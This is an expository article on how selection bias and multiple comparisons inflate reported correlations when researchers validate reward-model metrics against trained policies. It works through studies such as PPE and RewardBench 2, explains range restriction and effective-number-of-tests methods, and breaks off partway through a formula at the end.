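# Selection Bias and Multiple Comparisons When Choosing Metrics for Reward Models

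## How a reward model metric is validated

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number that scores how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train or steer language models, most familiarly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became widely known with ChatGPT. The real test of a reward model is the quality of the resulting language model. That test takes a lot of compute, so researchers look for measurements that take less and predict its result. Usually they compute many measurements for a few reward models and recommend the one that best tracks the quality of the resulting language models. That measurement's lead comes partly from real predictive power and partly from chance, and its correlation includes both if researchers report it without correction. Statisticians call this problem selection bias under multiple comparisons.

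### From human preferences to scores

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) breaks RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' requests. They then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling responses and scoring them with the reward model. The language model is called the policy, a reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions (here, the words).

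The preference data consist of pairs: two responses to the same prompt, one marked "chosen" and the other "rejected". The standard recipe, the Bradley-Terry model, converts the two scores into a probability that a human would choose response A over response B:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. These probabilities depend only on the difference between two responses' scores, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change them. A response that leads by 1 point has a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and one that leads by 3 points has a 95% chance.

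One way to check a reward model is to count how often it gives the chosen response the higher score on preference pairs it was not trained on. That share is the model's preference accuracy, and random guessing gives 50%.

### Three ways to use the scores

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest method. The developer draws N responses from the policy, scores them with the reward model and keeps the highest-scoring one. Studying this method takes little compute because the policy's weights never change, so the same responses can be reused for any number of reward models. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) drew 16 responses per prompt from a single 8-billion-parameter model and used each of 113 reward models to select among them.

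Proximal policy optimization (PPO) changes the policy's weights, so each reward model needs its own training run. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and PPO makes responses that scored better than expected more likely and the others less likely. This cycle repeats many times, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. As the policy changes, the reward model ends up scoring text unlike its training data, and training can amplify whatever the reward model wrongly scores high.

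In direct preference optimization (DPO), the developer uses the reward model only before training, to score sampled responses and build new chosen-rejected pairs from the scores. Training then raises the probability of each chosen response relative to its rejected partner. For example, in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) took the top-scoring of 16 responses as the chosen one and drew the rejected one at random from the ranking. This method also requires training one policy per reward model.

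### Why accuracy stands in for training

Running PPO with a reward model takes far more compute than benchmarking it. Malik and colleagues spent about 30 GPU-hours running their benchmark on 160 reward models. A single PPO run took them two days on 16 GPUs, which is 768 GPU-hours, or roughly four thousand times the compute needed to benchmark one reward model. They ran PPO with 17 reward models and best-of-N with 113. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, also put a run at hundreds of GPU-hours, and say that teams therefore test most changes to a reward model on short runs or not at all.

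Benchmarks of preference accuracy are an imperfect substitute for testing a reward model in training. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) calls the discrepancy between a reward model's benchmark accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces the "proxy gap". *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found that reward models with similar accuracy could give varying results when used to pick the best of 32 responses. One reason is that accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally. Shang, Strauss and colleagues proved in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) that, for a simplified policy, a wrong score on a response the policy rarely generates has a negligible effect on training, and some errors speed up improvement.

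If plain accuracy is an unreliable guide to policy quality, another metric might do better. A candidate metric is any number that might predict policy quality and that a researcher can compute without training a policy, such as accuracy on mathematics prompts only or the spread of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's responses. Testing whether a candidate metric does predict policy quality requires at least a few training runs.

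### The procedure

A validation study goes roughly like this.

1. Assemble a pool of reward models. Its size is n.
2. Compute every candidate metric for every reward model in the pool.
3. Obtain a policy for each reward model, by PPO, DPO or a similar method, holding the starting model, the prompts and the settings as constant as possible. With best-of-N, the selected responses take the place of a trained policy's output.
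4. Measure how good each policy is. This is the downstream outcome, and studies measure it very differently: Malik and colleagues averaged scores on standard tests, Frick and colleagues collected votes from human users, and Shang and colleagues used a separate reward model as a simulated ground truth.
5. Correlate each metric with the downstream outcome across the pool.

Testing a metric in this way is called meta-evaluation, and the practice is older than RLHF. In the position paper *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) points out that reward models do the same job as the automatic metrics long used to grade machine translations and summaries. Both score generated text, and the scores should agree with human judgment. Gehrmann supports this with a small experiment on a reward model benchmark for translation. CometKiwi, a three-year-old translation metric with 550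 million parameters, picked the better translation into Chinese in 86% of hard cases, against 80% for GPT-4o, but it did much worse than GPT-4o on translations from Chinese into English. Despite the overlap between research on reward models and research on metrics, citations from one field to the other make up less than a tenth of the total by Gehrmann's count.

The translation field has run yearly meta-evaluations of its metrics since 2007. It distinguishes segment-level tests, which check whether a metric ranks individual outputs correctly, from system-level tests, which check whether it ranks whole translation systems correctly. A metric can pass one and fail the other. Gehrmann suspects that this distinction explains part of the weak link between reward model benchmarks and policies, since benchmarks report overall accuracy and ignore calibration (whether the size of a score difference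 means anything). The system-level test is the closer analogue for validating reward model metrics. In that test, each translation system supplies one data point, however many sentences it translated.

### The statistics on six reward models

In this invented example of the correlation in step 5, six reward models have the following accuracies on 10,000 preference pairs. A developer has trained a policy with each model and measured how often the policy's answers beat those of a fixed opponent.

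| Reward model | Preference accuracy (%) | Policy win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 62 | 48 |
| B | 66 | 55 |
| C | 70 | 51 |
| D | 74 | 60 |
| E | 78 | 54 |
| F | 82 | 59 |

Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line. For each reward model, take the distance of its accuracy from the average accuracy (72) and the distance of its win rate from the average win rate (54.5), multiply the two, and add up the products. Dividing by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared distances puts the result between −1 and 1:

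r = 122 / √(280 × 105.5) ≈ 0.71

Spearman correlation applies the same idea to ranks, so it only asks whether the order agrees. With d for the difference between a reward model's two ranks, the squared differences add up to 14, and

ρ = 1 − 6 × 14 / (6 × 35) = 0.60

Whether these two correlations mean anything depends on how easily chance produces values this large. The null hypothesis is that the metric and the outcome are unrelated, in which case all 720 possible orderings of the six policies are equally likely. The p-value is the probability, under the null hypothesis, of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one. Here 174 of the 720 orderings give a Spearman correlation of 0.60 or more in either direction, so p ≈ 0.24. For the Pearson correlation, the usual formula gives p ≈ 0.11. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when p is below 0.05, so neither correlation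 is significant. Even with this threshold, a worthless metric will pass about one time in twenty, which is called a false positive.

A 95% confidence interval is more informative. If the study were repeated many times with fresh reward models, 95% of the intervals computed this way would contain the true correlation. For the Pearson correlation of 0.71 across six reward models, the interval runs from about −0.24 to 0.97, so the result is compatible with a nearly perfect metric and also with one that has a weak negative correlation.

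Published pools are often not much larger. *PRMB* (2026), a benchmark for reward models in counselling dialogue, reports a Spearman correlation of 0.700 (p ≈ 0.036) between its own scores and best-of-N outcomes, and 0.633 (p ≈ 0.067) for RewardBench 2. Those p-values match a pool of nine reward models. With so few models, swapping two neighbours in the outcome ranking can change the coefficient by the full difference between the two benchmarks, so it would be rash to read much into only one p-value falling below 0.05.

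### Reward models are the unit of analysis

The 10,000 preference pairs in the invented example are enough to measure each reward model's accuracy precisely. An accuracy of 72% on 10,000 pairs has a margin of error of about 0.9 percentage points, far smaller than the 20-point gap between reward models A and F. Using 40,000 pairs would halve that margin but barely change the confidence interval for the correlation, which would still be calculated from only six reward models. Narrowing that interval requires more reward models. With 50, the same Pearson correlation of 0.71 would have an interval from about 0.54 to 0.83.

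This is easy to lose sight of, because the large numbers in a validation study tend to be the ones that don't count here. Frick and colleagues collected 16,038 human preference pairs but could afford to train policies with only nine reward models. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models, three times each, for 156 runs. The repeats average out the randomness of training, which is useful, but each of their correlations still has n = 13. Nor do four language models turn 13 reward models into 52, since the same 13 come back every time with the same quirks. (Their Spearman correlations between accuracy-type metrics and policy improvement stayed below 0.4.)

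A single reward model can greatly change the measured correlation between benchmark scores and PPO results. Malik and colleagues published both for each of their 17 reward models, and the Pearson correlation calculated from those figures is about 0.72. But one of the 17 was deliberately trained on flipped preference labels. It scored 6.1 on the benchmark and produced a policy with an average test score of 38.0, while the other 16 policies averaged between 54.2 and 60.7. Without that reward model, the correlation falls to about 0.21. The Spearman correlation, which ignores how far away an outlier lies, is close to zero even with all 17 included.

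Malik and colleagues acknowledge these limits. They describe the benchmark as a rough signal for PPO at the low end of the scale, and they report that reward models built from a different model line than the policy scored high on the benchmark but did poorly in PPO. For best-of-N, they found a Pearson correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.82 to 0.91. The same benchmark can therefore have a well-supported correlation with best-of-N performance but a fragile one with PPO performance, and the number of preference pairs in it does not explain the difference.

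### Choosing among many metrics

Suppose the developer with the six reward models now computes thirty candidate metrics and keeps the one with the highest correlation. Each observed correlation depends partly on the metric's real predictive power and partly on which six reward models happened to be in the pool, and with only six points the effect of chance can be large. Choosing the highest correlation therefore favours metrics that happen to suit this pool as well as metrics that predict well. The chance advantage won't carry over to the next reward model someone wants to judge, so the published correlation overstates the metric's predictive power. This overstatement is metric selection bias. Its size depends on how many reward models are in the pool and on how many correlations the researchers could have reported, a number that is usually larger than it looks.

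## Counting the comparisons in a validation study

The developer in the invented example kept the best of thirty candidate metrics, but the number of comparisons is probably higher than thirty, because the developer could also have switched from Pearson to Spearman, dropped an odd reward model or judged the policies on a different test. The family of comparisons includes every correlation that the researchers would have presented as their main result if it had come out highest, and m is the number of correlations in the family.

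Eight kinds of choice enlarge the family:

| Choice | Typical options |
|---|---|
| Score computed for each reward model | preference accuracy, calibration, quality of the response it picks |
| Prompt domain | all prompts, mathematics, coding, a single language |
| Way of combining domains | mean, worst domain, weighted mean |
| Agreement coefficient | Pearson, Spearman, a coefficient that favours the top ranks |
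| Outcome measure | human votes, votes adjusted for style, test scores, ratings by another model |
| Training algorithm | best-of-N, DPO, PPO |
| Exclusions | tied pairs, very easy prompts, outlying reward models |
| Unreported attempts | discarded metrics, earlier versions of the data, abandoned runs |

When researchers can combine options freely, the number of possible comparisons multiplies. Three scores on five domains give 15 correlations, a choice between two coefficients doubles that to 30, and a choice between two outcome measures doubles it again to 60. This can happen without bad faith, since each option can be reasonable.

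### The PPE experiment

Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), the benchmark that Frick and colleagues released in 2024, is a good example for counting comparisons because its tables contain most of the numbers needed. It was also an early attempt to compute many candidate metrics, train policies, collect human votes on the policies and see which metrics had predicted the votes, all in one study.

The nine reward models were popular and fairly new, and they scored highly on RewardBench, an earlier benchmark of chosen-rejected pairs covering chat, safety and reasoning. Every policy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. The researchers took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers, and 1,000 from two standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. The starting model generated 16 responses to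 each of the 8,000 prompts, and the researchers used each reward model to build a separate DPO training set from the same 128,000 responses. The nine training pipelines differed only in the reward model.

The team put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena in September 2024, alongside three unmodified Llama models for reference. Over six days, users cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing. The team then used a Bradley-Terry model to convert the votes into Arena scores. The last column below shows one candidate metric, each reward model's accuracy on PPE's full set of human preference pairs.

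| Reward model | Arena score of its policy | 95% interval | Preference accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 1216 | 1206–1226 | 66.56 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 1209 | 1199–1219 | 64.59 |
| InternLM2-7B | 1204 | 1194–1212 | 62.05 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | 1200 | 1191–1209 | 59.12 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 1189 | 1181–1198 | 60.57 |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | 1176 | 1166–1185 | 62.37 |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 56.62 |
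| InternLM2-20B | 1173 | 1163–1182 | 61.00 |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 1172 | 1163–1180 | 59.28 |

These scores use the chess rating scale, on which the 44-point gap between the top and bottom policies means the top one wins about 56% of the time. The intervals of the top four policies lie entirely above those of the bottom four, but within each group they overlap heavily. The bottom four also scored slightly below the untrained starting model, which scored 1178 with an interval of 1168 to 1187, so DPO with those reward models did not visibly improve it. The votes mostly separate the reward models into two groups, with ArmoRM in between. A metric that separates the two groups will correlate well with these scores even if it orders the models within each group at random.

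### Seventy-four correlations and more

PPE's candidate metrics come from two datasets. The human preference dataset contains votes on pairs of answers from 20 well-known language models and yields seven metrics. One is accuracy. Three compare how the reward model rates the 20 language models with how people rate them, using Spearman and Kendall correlations on ranks and a Pearson correlation on win rates. The other three concern confidence, for example whether a reward model is overconfident when it places one language model above another.

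The correctness dataset has 32 responses to each prompt. The prompts are questions with checkable answers, drawn from five tests. The dataset's five metrics are accuracy, the area under the ROC curve (AUC, the chance that a correct response outscores an incorrect one), and three summaries of how good the reward model's chosen response is as the number of candidates rises from 1 to 32.

The researchers crossed metrics and domains only within each dataset, so the study has fewer than the 144 combinations that the abstract's 12 metrics and 12 domains might suggest.

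| Correlations with the Arena scores | Number |
|---|---|
| Correctness: 5 metrics × 5 tests | 25 |
| Human preference: 7 metrics × 7 prompt categories | 49 |
| Subtotal | 74 |
| Correctness metrics averaged over the five tests | 5 |
| Both grids and the averages again, with style-controlled Arena scores | 79 |
| Quantile sweep: 7 metrics × 5 settings (an assumed round number) | 35 |
| Total | 193 |

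The style-controlled scores adjust the votes for the length and formatting of the answers. The quantile sweep combines scores across domains. For each metric, the researchers put the scores from six prompt categories on a common scale and summarized each reward model by a quantile of its six scores. Quantile 0 is the reward model's score in its worst category, and quantile 1 is its score in its best. Any value in between is possible, so the count of five settings is only an illustration.

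The appendix scores every reward model on 19 subsets of the human preference data, including ten individual languages and the pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer. Apart from the whole set and the six categories of the quantile sweep, this leaves twelve subsets. Applying seven metrics to each would add 84 correlations, for a total of 277.

A large share of the comparisons in this total are near-duplicates. For instance, the raw and style-controlled Arena scores correlate at above 0.99 across the nine reward models, so repeating the analysis with the second set adds few new chances for a spurious correlation. Still, 74 is a conservative count of the reported correlations, and with nine reward models, the best of 74 metrics with no predictive value could show a strong correlation by chance.

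Exclusions are harder to count because the discarded versions have no published numbers. Frick and colleagues left tied votes out of the accuracy metric, generally dropped correctness prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were right, and scored five further reward models on the benchmark without training policies for them. These decisions all have sensible reasons, and nothing suggests that the researchers made them after looking at the correlations. But a reader can't tell from a finished paper whether a cutoff of 10% was the first one tried, or how many metrics were left out of the grid. A count based on a publication is therefore a lower bound on m unless the researchers logged their attempts.

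### What PPE found

On the human preference data, accuracy was the best predictor of the policies' Arena scores. The Pearson metric on win rates and two of the confidence metrics had some predictive power. The two rank-correlation metrics had almost none. The published tables give a correlation of about −0.05 between the Spearman metric on the full preference set and the Arena scores. Skywork-Gemma-2-27B, for example, ranked the 20 language models more like people did than any of the other eight reward models, but it had the lowest accuracy on individual pairs, and its policy finished near the bottom.

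AUC and accuracy did best among the metrics on the correctness data, and mathematics was the most predictive single test. Human preference accuracy beat the correctness metrics overall, although its advantage shrank slightly with style-controlled votes.

The paper's conclusion reports a correlation of 0.77 between the benchmark and downstream performance, without specifying the metric or prompt category. The published scores give a correlation of 0.71 for accuracy on the full preference set and 0.79 for accuracy on coding prompts alone. The type of coefficient is also slightly unclear, because the captions describe Pearson correlations between rankings, which would make them Spearman correlations. This makes little difference for overall accuracy, where the correlation is 0.67 on ranks and 0.71 on scores. In the quantile sweep, the correlation for accuracy peaked at 0.80 at a low quantile,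 where the researchers judged each reward model by its weaker categories.

With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval from about 0.22 to 0.95, before adjusting for selection. The differences among 0.71, 0.77 and 0.80 are far too small to support preferring one variant over another.

The ranking of domains looks especially fragile. In the correctness data, accuracy on the mathematics test correlates with the Arena scores at about 0.75 and accuracy on the coding test at about 0.41. In the human preference data the order is reversed, with 0.79 for coding prompts and 0.57 for mathematics prompts, the lowest of the seven categories. The two datasets measure different things, so both results could be real. But someone who had seen only one grid could have convincingly explained why accuracy on mathematics, or on coding, indicates the quality of a reward model.

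### Explanations that came after the result

Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy performs best because it checks preferences pair by pair, while the rank correlations compress thousands of judgments into one ordering of 20 language models. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, the team's summary of the work, builds on this explanation to suggest that accuracy may suit reward models meant for training and Spearman correlation may suit judges meant for ranking language models.

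The explanation is plausible and resembles the distinction between segment-level and system-level tests in machine translation. But the paper's methods section introduces the correlation metrics with the intuition that they capture overall similarity to human preference, and that intuition would have served as the explanation if those metrics had performed best.

For the low quantiles, the researchers propose that a reward model must be reliable everywhere because the policy can exploit any weak domain during training. The pattern held for six of the seven metrics, which counts in its favour, though all seven come from the same pairs and the same nine reward models. The explanation is also in some tension with another in the same paper. The researchers suggest that the metrics based on choosing among many responses did less well because DPO trains on responses collected beforehand, which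 may make those metrics less relevant than they would be for a method more prone to over-optimization. If that is right, a policy trained with DPO also has less opportunity to exploit a reward model's weak domains.

The researchers word these explanations cautiously ("one possible reason", "we posit"), and they are useful as hypotheses for the next study, but they are not additional evidence for the correlations that prompted them. Testing a hypothesis written down before the votes came in, such as "accuracy will predict better than Spearman correlation", would have involved one comparison instead of dozens.

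The researchers acknowledge other limits. Cost kept them from testing more than nine reward models. DPO may place different demands on a reward model than PPO, where over-optimization is a bigger risk. The researchers confine their results to the starting model and algorithm they used. They also acknowledge that benchmark data could leak into the training of future reward models. Their limitations section does not discuss how many correlations they compared.

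### Why RewardBench came out negative

In PPE, higher scores on its predecessor, RewardBench, correlated with worse policies across the nine reward models. Frick and colleagues take this as a sign that RewardBench no longer tracks downstream performance among top models.

Another explanation is how they assembled the pool. They deliberately picked high scorers on RewardBench because they expected these to be the hardest to tell apart. Choosing only high scorers narrows the range of RewardBench scores in the pool, which lowers the correlation even when the benchmark works just as well. Statisticians call this range restriction. For example, height predicts success at basketball in the general population, but much less among professional players, who are nearly all tall.

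The size of the effect follows from a standard formula. Let r be the correlation across all reward models and u the ratio of the spread (standard deviation) of benchmark scores in the selected pool to the spread among all reward models. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, the correlation in the selected pool is

r_selected = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Suppose RewardBench correlates with policy quality at 0.70 across all reward models, and selection cuts the spread of its scores to a third. The correlation in the selected pool would fall to 0.31. With only nine reward models, sampling error would push the observed correlation below zero about one time in five. The actual spread in PPE's pool may have been wider or narrower than this. Range restriction of this kind pulls a correlation towards zero but can't make it negative by itself, so a negative correlation could reflect either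 sampling error or a real reversal among top models.

Selecting reward models on RewardBench narrowed the range of RewardBench scores but left the range of PPE's accuracy metric intact. Across all 14 reward models that the team scored, accuracy ran from 56.6% to 66.6%, and the nine in the training experiment include both the highest and the lowest. PPE's headline correlation also came from a family of at least 74 correlations, while RewardBench had only a few scores. Comparing 0.77 with a negative number therefore overstates how much better PPE is, though by how much is hard to say.

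The negative correlation supports the narrower, practical conclusion that the ranking among RewardBench's leaders gave developers no useful guidance on whether to choose the highest scorer.

The choice of reward models in a pool can also inflate a correlation. Malik and colleagues trained one reward model on flipped labels, and it widened the range of their PPO pool so much that it produced most of the correlation. Researchers should therefore count each defensible choice of pool as an analytic option, just like a choice of metric.

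### Measuring accuracy in different ways

Accuracy is more than one metric, because it depends on which prompts and responses make up the test. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* varied both in a controlled setting. The researchers trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, flipping a different share of the preference labels for each. They then treated each reward model in turn as the true standard of quality and the other nine as imperfect copies, which gives 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared a policy optimized for the copy with one optimized for the true standard, and measured what share of the second policy's improvement, as scored by the true standard, the first achieved.

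Accuracy on the original RewardBench pairs predicted this outcome fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. The researchers then kept the prompts and replaced the responses with ones from a single language model at a time:

| Source of the test responses | Spearman, best-of-N | Spearman, PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Original RewardBench responses | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
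| Llama-3-8B (the policy's starting model) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

Among the four replacement sets, Vicuna's responses gave the best accuracy test for best-of-N and the worst for PPO, and Llama's gave the reverse. The reported uncertainties are mostly 0.03 to 0.05, so some of these gaps may be noise. A researcher who tried all five sets and kept the best would still choose a different set for each training algorithm.

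The type of prompt made a larger difference. The study split accuracy and outcomes into five prompt categories and correlated every combination, which gave 25 correlations for each algorithm. The 50 correlations ranged from 0.145 to 0.717. The lowest was between accuracy on mathematics prompts and mathematics outcomes with PPO, while the same pair correlated at 0.61 with best-of-N. With PPO, accuracy on safety prompts was the best predictor in four of the five outcome categories, including mathematics. The researchers suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO, but they again proposed this explanation after seeing the results.

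They also found that rewriting the test prompts to differ from those used to judge the policy weakened the correlation for PPO. In PPE, the human preference pairs, most of the training prompts and the final votes come from Chatbot Arena, while the correctness prompts come from elsewhere. Part of the advantage of human preference accuracy may therefore reflect this shared source.

Using more responses per prompt in the accuracy test raised the correlation even when the researchers held the sample size or annotation budget constant, and this improvement seems more likely to generalize. The main reservation is that all 90 pairs come from ten reward models that differ mainly in how much label noise was in their training data, whereas reward models in practice differ in their data, size and training method. Shang and colleagues found correlations below 0.4 for accuracy-type metrics, which suggests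 that a correlation of 0.75 is too optimistic for a more varied pool.

### The same rankings under two coefficients

After fixing the metric, the pool and the outcomes, a researcher still has to choose a coefficient to measure agreement. *Personalized RewardBench* tests whether reward models can recognize answers that fit a particular user's stated needs. To validate the benchmark, its researchers compared reward models' accuracy with the results of best-of-N and PPO, using a policy of half a billion parameters and a larger language model as judge. For best-of-N, they report an agreement of 0.918 with one coefficient and 0.257 with another, both calculated from the same two rankings.

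| Reward model | Rank on the benchmark | Rank by best-of-N result |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 1 | 1 |
| Skywork-V2-8B | 2 | 5 |
| Skywork-V2-1B | 3 | 3 |
| Skywork-V2-3B | 4 | 4 |
| InternLM2-20B | 5 | 6 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 6 | 2 |

The lower figure is the Spearman correlation. The squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 6 × 26 / 210 = 0.257. This value also indicates the size of the pool. With six reward models and no ties, Spearman correlations are always odd multiples of 1/35, and 0.257 is 9/35. No other pool of fewer than 14 models could produce it. The appendix confirms that the analysis used six models. Under the null hypothesis, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 66% of the time.

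The higher figure is the normalized discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a measure from research on search engines that rewards putting the best items first. Here the reward model with the best downstream result is worth 63 points, and the others are worth 31, 15, 7, 3 and 1. The measure divides each value by log₂(position + 1), where position is the place the benchmark gives that reward model, and adds up the results. It then divides the sum by the sum for a perfect ordering:

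NDCG = 86.84 / 94.59 = 0.918

InternLM2-7B alone contributes 63 of those 86.84 points. Any ordering that puts the best reward model first scores at least 0.898, however badly it ranks the other five, and random orderings average about 0.70. An NDCG of 0.918 is therefore much less impressive than a correlation of 0.918 would be, and about 13% of random orderings do at least as well. The benchmark ranked InternLM2-1.8B last, though that model came second in both best-of-N and PPO, and this error barely lowers the NDCG.

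A top-weighted measure makes sense, as the researchers argue, because a developer mostly wants to find the best reward model and cares little about the order of the rest. Their benchmark also beat two earlier personalized ones on all four coefficients they report, for both best-of-N and PPO, so the choice of coefficient changed how strong the result looked but not which benchmark won. Three benchmarks, four coefficients and two optimization methods give 24 figures, all based on the same six reward models.

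According to the appendix, the rankings are reliable because each accuracy comes from roughly a thousand pairs, with a margin of error of about three percentage points. As in the invented example, precise accuracies don't make the correlation precise. They also don't fully establish the ranking, because Skywork-V2-1B and Skywork-V2-3B, which rank third and fourth, differ by only 0.1 points in average accuracy.

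### What later studies have changed

In 2024, PPE and *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* set the pattern for validating reward model metrics against optimized policies. Since then, Malik and colleagues have enlarged the best-of-N pool, Shang and colleagues have varied the starting model, and *PRMB* and *Personalized RewardBench* have applied the method to counselling and personalization.

Pools of reward models with trained policies are still small, with between six and 17 models in the studies discussed here. PPE looked for the best metric in a large grid, whereas developers of a new benchmark usually present one main score and claim that it outperforms earlier benchmarks. This reduces the number of candidate metrics that readers see, but researchers can still choose among domains, coefficients, outcomes and pools. Part of the search also now happens during the benchmark's development,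 and the versions tried before the published one are seldom counted.

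## How high the best correlation climbs by chance

Even if none of the candidate metrics has any predictive value, their correlations with policy quality will scatter around zero, and a researcher who picks the highest will nearly always find a positive correlation. A short calculation gives the typical value of that highest correlation for any pool size n and number of comparisons m.

### From one worthless metric to the best of many

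The calculation starts with a single metric. Statisticians convert its correlation r into a quantity called t:

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

If the metric is unrelated to the outcome, and the outcomes are roughly normally distributed, t follows Student's t distribution with n − 2 degrees of freedom. This distribution is bell-shaped with heavier tails than the normal, and standard software gives the probability that t exceeds any given value. With nine reward models, a correlation of 0.54 gives t = 1.70, and an unrelated metric exceeds that with probability p = 0.067.

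Now take m worthless metrics that are independent of one another. Each has a probability of 1 − p of staying below r, so the probability that all of them do is (1 − p)^m. The winner's median is the correlation at which this probability equals one half:

(1 − p)^m = 0.5, so p = 1 − 0.5^(1/m)

For ten metrics, p is 0.067. With nine reward models, a worthless metric has that probability of reaching a correlation of 0.54 or higher, so the best of ten such metrics has a median correlation of 0.54. For other values of m, the median is r = t / √(t² + n − 2), where t is the value with tail probability p.

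| Reward models (n) | m = 1 | m = 10 | m = 30 | m = 74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.00 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| 9 | 0.00 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 17 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.33 |

Adding reward models lowers the best chance correlation much more than dropping metrics does. With nine reward models, cutting the number of metrics from 74 to 30 lowers it only from 0.76 to 0.68. Keeping all 74 metrics and increasing the number of reward models to 50 lowers it to 0.33. Each extra metric also raises it by less than the one before. With nine reward models, even the broader count of 277 correlations for PPE would raise it only from 0.76 to 0.84.

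If a researcher would have accepted a strong negative correlation just as readily, m doubles. The formula also fails if the pool contains an extreme outlier, such as the reward model that Malik and colleagues trained on flipped labels, because that one point dominates every correlation.

In *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015) use the term "maximum spurious correlation" for the highest correlation that unrelated predictors reach with an outcome. Geometrically, each metric and the outcome are directions on a sphere, and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. The metric with the highest correlation is the one whose random direction lands closest to the outcome's. In a small pool the sphere has few dimensions, so it doesn't take many random directions for one to land close.

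The main example from Fan and colleagues uses gene expression data from 90 people. A standard selection procedure picked 25 predictors out of 47,292, and the fitted values had a correlation of 0.92 with the target. Fan and colleagues argue that this correlation is unimpressive unless it exceeds what the same search would usually find in pure noise. The highest correlation found by chance also rises much faster when a search covers weighted combinations of predictors, as this one did, than when it covers single predictors.

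### Comparing the table with PPE's 0.77

Frick and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.77 across nine reward models, and the table gives 0.76 for the best of 74 worthless metrics. If PPE's 74 metrics were all worthless and independent, the best one would reach at least 0.77 about 43% of the time.

This doesn't show that the 0.77 is noise. The 74 metrics overlap heavily, so they are far from independent. Accuracy was also the leading candidate beforehand, since RewardBench already used it and it is close to what reward model training optimizes. A reader who would only ever have looked at accuracy on the full preference set is making one comparison, with a correlation of 0.71. A single worthless metric would reach a correlation that high by chance about 1.6% of the time.

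Accuracy also did well in several prompt categories, and its correlation was at least 0.57 in all seven. The categories share reward models, policies and many of the same votes, so their results are far from independent. Still, this pattern is less suspicious than a high correlation in one category and none in the rest. PPE is decent evidence that accuracy has some predictive value, but we can learn little from it about how much.

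### The effective number of comparisons

The effective number of comparisons is the number of independent tests that would give the same chance of a false positive as the m overlapping tests. If 74 worthless metrics behave like 20 independent ones, the chance that the best of them reaches a correlation of 0.77 or above falls from 43% to about 14%. If they behave like 10, it falls to about 7%.

Shuffling gives the most direct estimate. Assign the nine policies' scores to the reward models at random, leave the table of metrics alone, recompute all 74 correlations and record the highest. A few thousand repetitions show how high the winner gets by chance with the metrics' real overlap intact. Suppose the median of these winners is 0.60. With nine reward models, a single worthless metric exceeds 0.60 with probability p = 0.044, and solving the earlier equation for m gives

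m_eff = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 15

Geneticists have used this idea for years, because neighbouring DNA variants carry much of the same information. *Gene-Based Tests of Association* treats shuffling as the exact method and the effective number as a faster approximation.

The fast methods need only the correlations among the m metrics. They compute the eigenvalues (λ) of the correlation matrix, which measure how much of the total variation lies along each of m perpendicular directions. The eigenvalues add up to m. If the metrics are uncorrelated, every eigenvalue is 1, and if they are identical, one eigenvalue is m and the others are 0.

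*A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium* gives the formulas by Nyholt and by Li and Ji, and the software package poolR (2024) also implements those by Galwey and by Gao. The last column below shows their results for an invented set of ten metrics in which every pair correlates at 0.8. The correlation matrix for this set has one eigenvalue of 8.2 and nine of 0.2.

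| Method | Formula | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| Nyholt | 1 + (m − 1)(1 − Var(λ)/m) | 4.2 |
| Li and Ji | 1 for each eigenvalue of at least 1, plus the fractional parts of all eigenvalues | 3.0 |
| Galwey | (Σ√λ)² / Σλ | 4.7 |
| Gao | number of largest eigenvalues needed to pass 99.5% of the total | 10 |

For a threshold of 0.77 and nine reward models, a calculation from the definition gives roughly 5. Gao's method finds no overlap here because its cutoff is strict. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, which also had many overlapping measures, in its case of biological age, used a 90% cutoff, which would give 5 here. Li and Ji's formula gives the lowest estimate here, yet *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* found that it agreed well with simulations on genetic data. Trying more than one method is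 worthwhile, as is checking the result by shuffling where possible.

Nyholt's formula has a simpler equivalent, in which r̄² is the average squared correlation between pairs of metrics:

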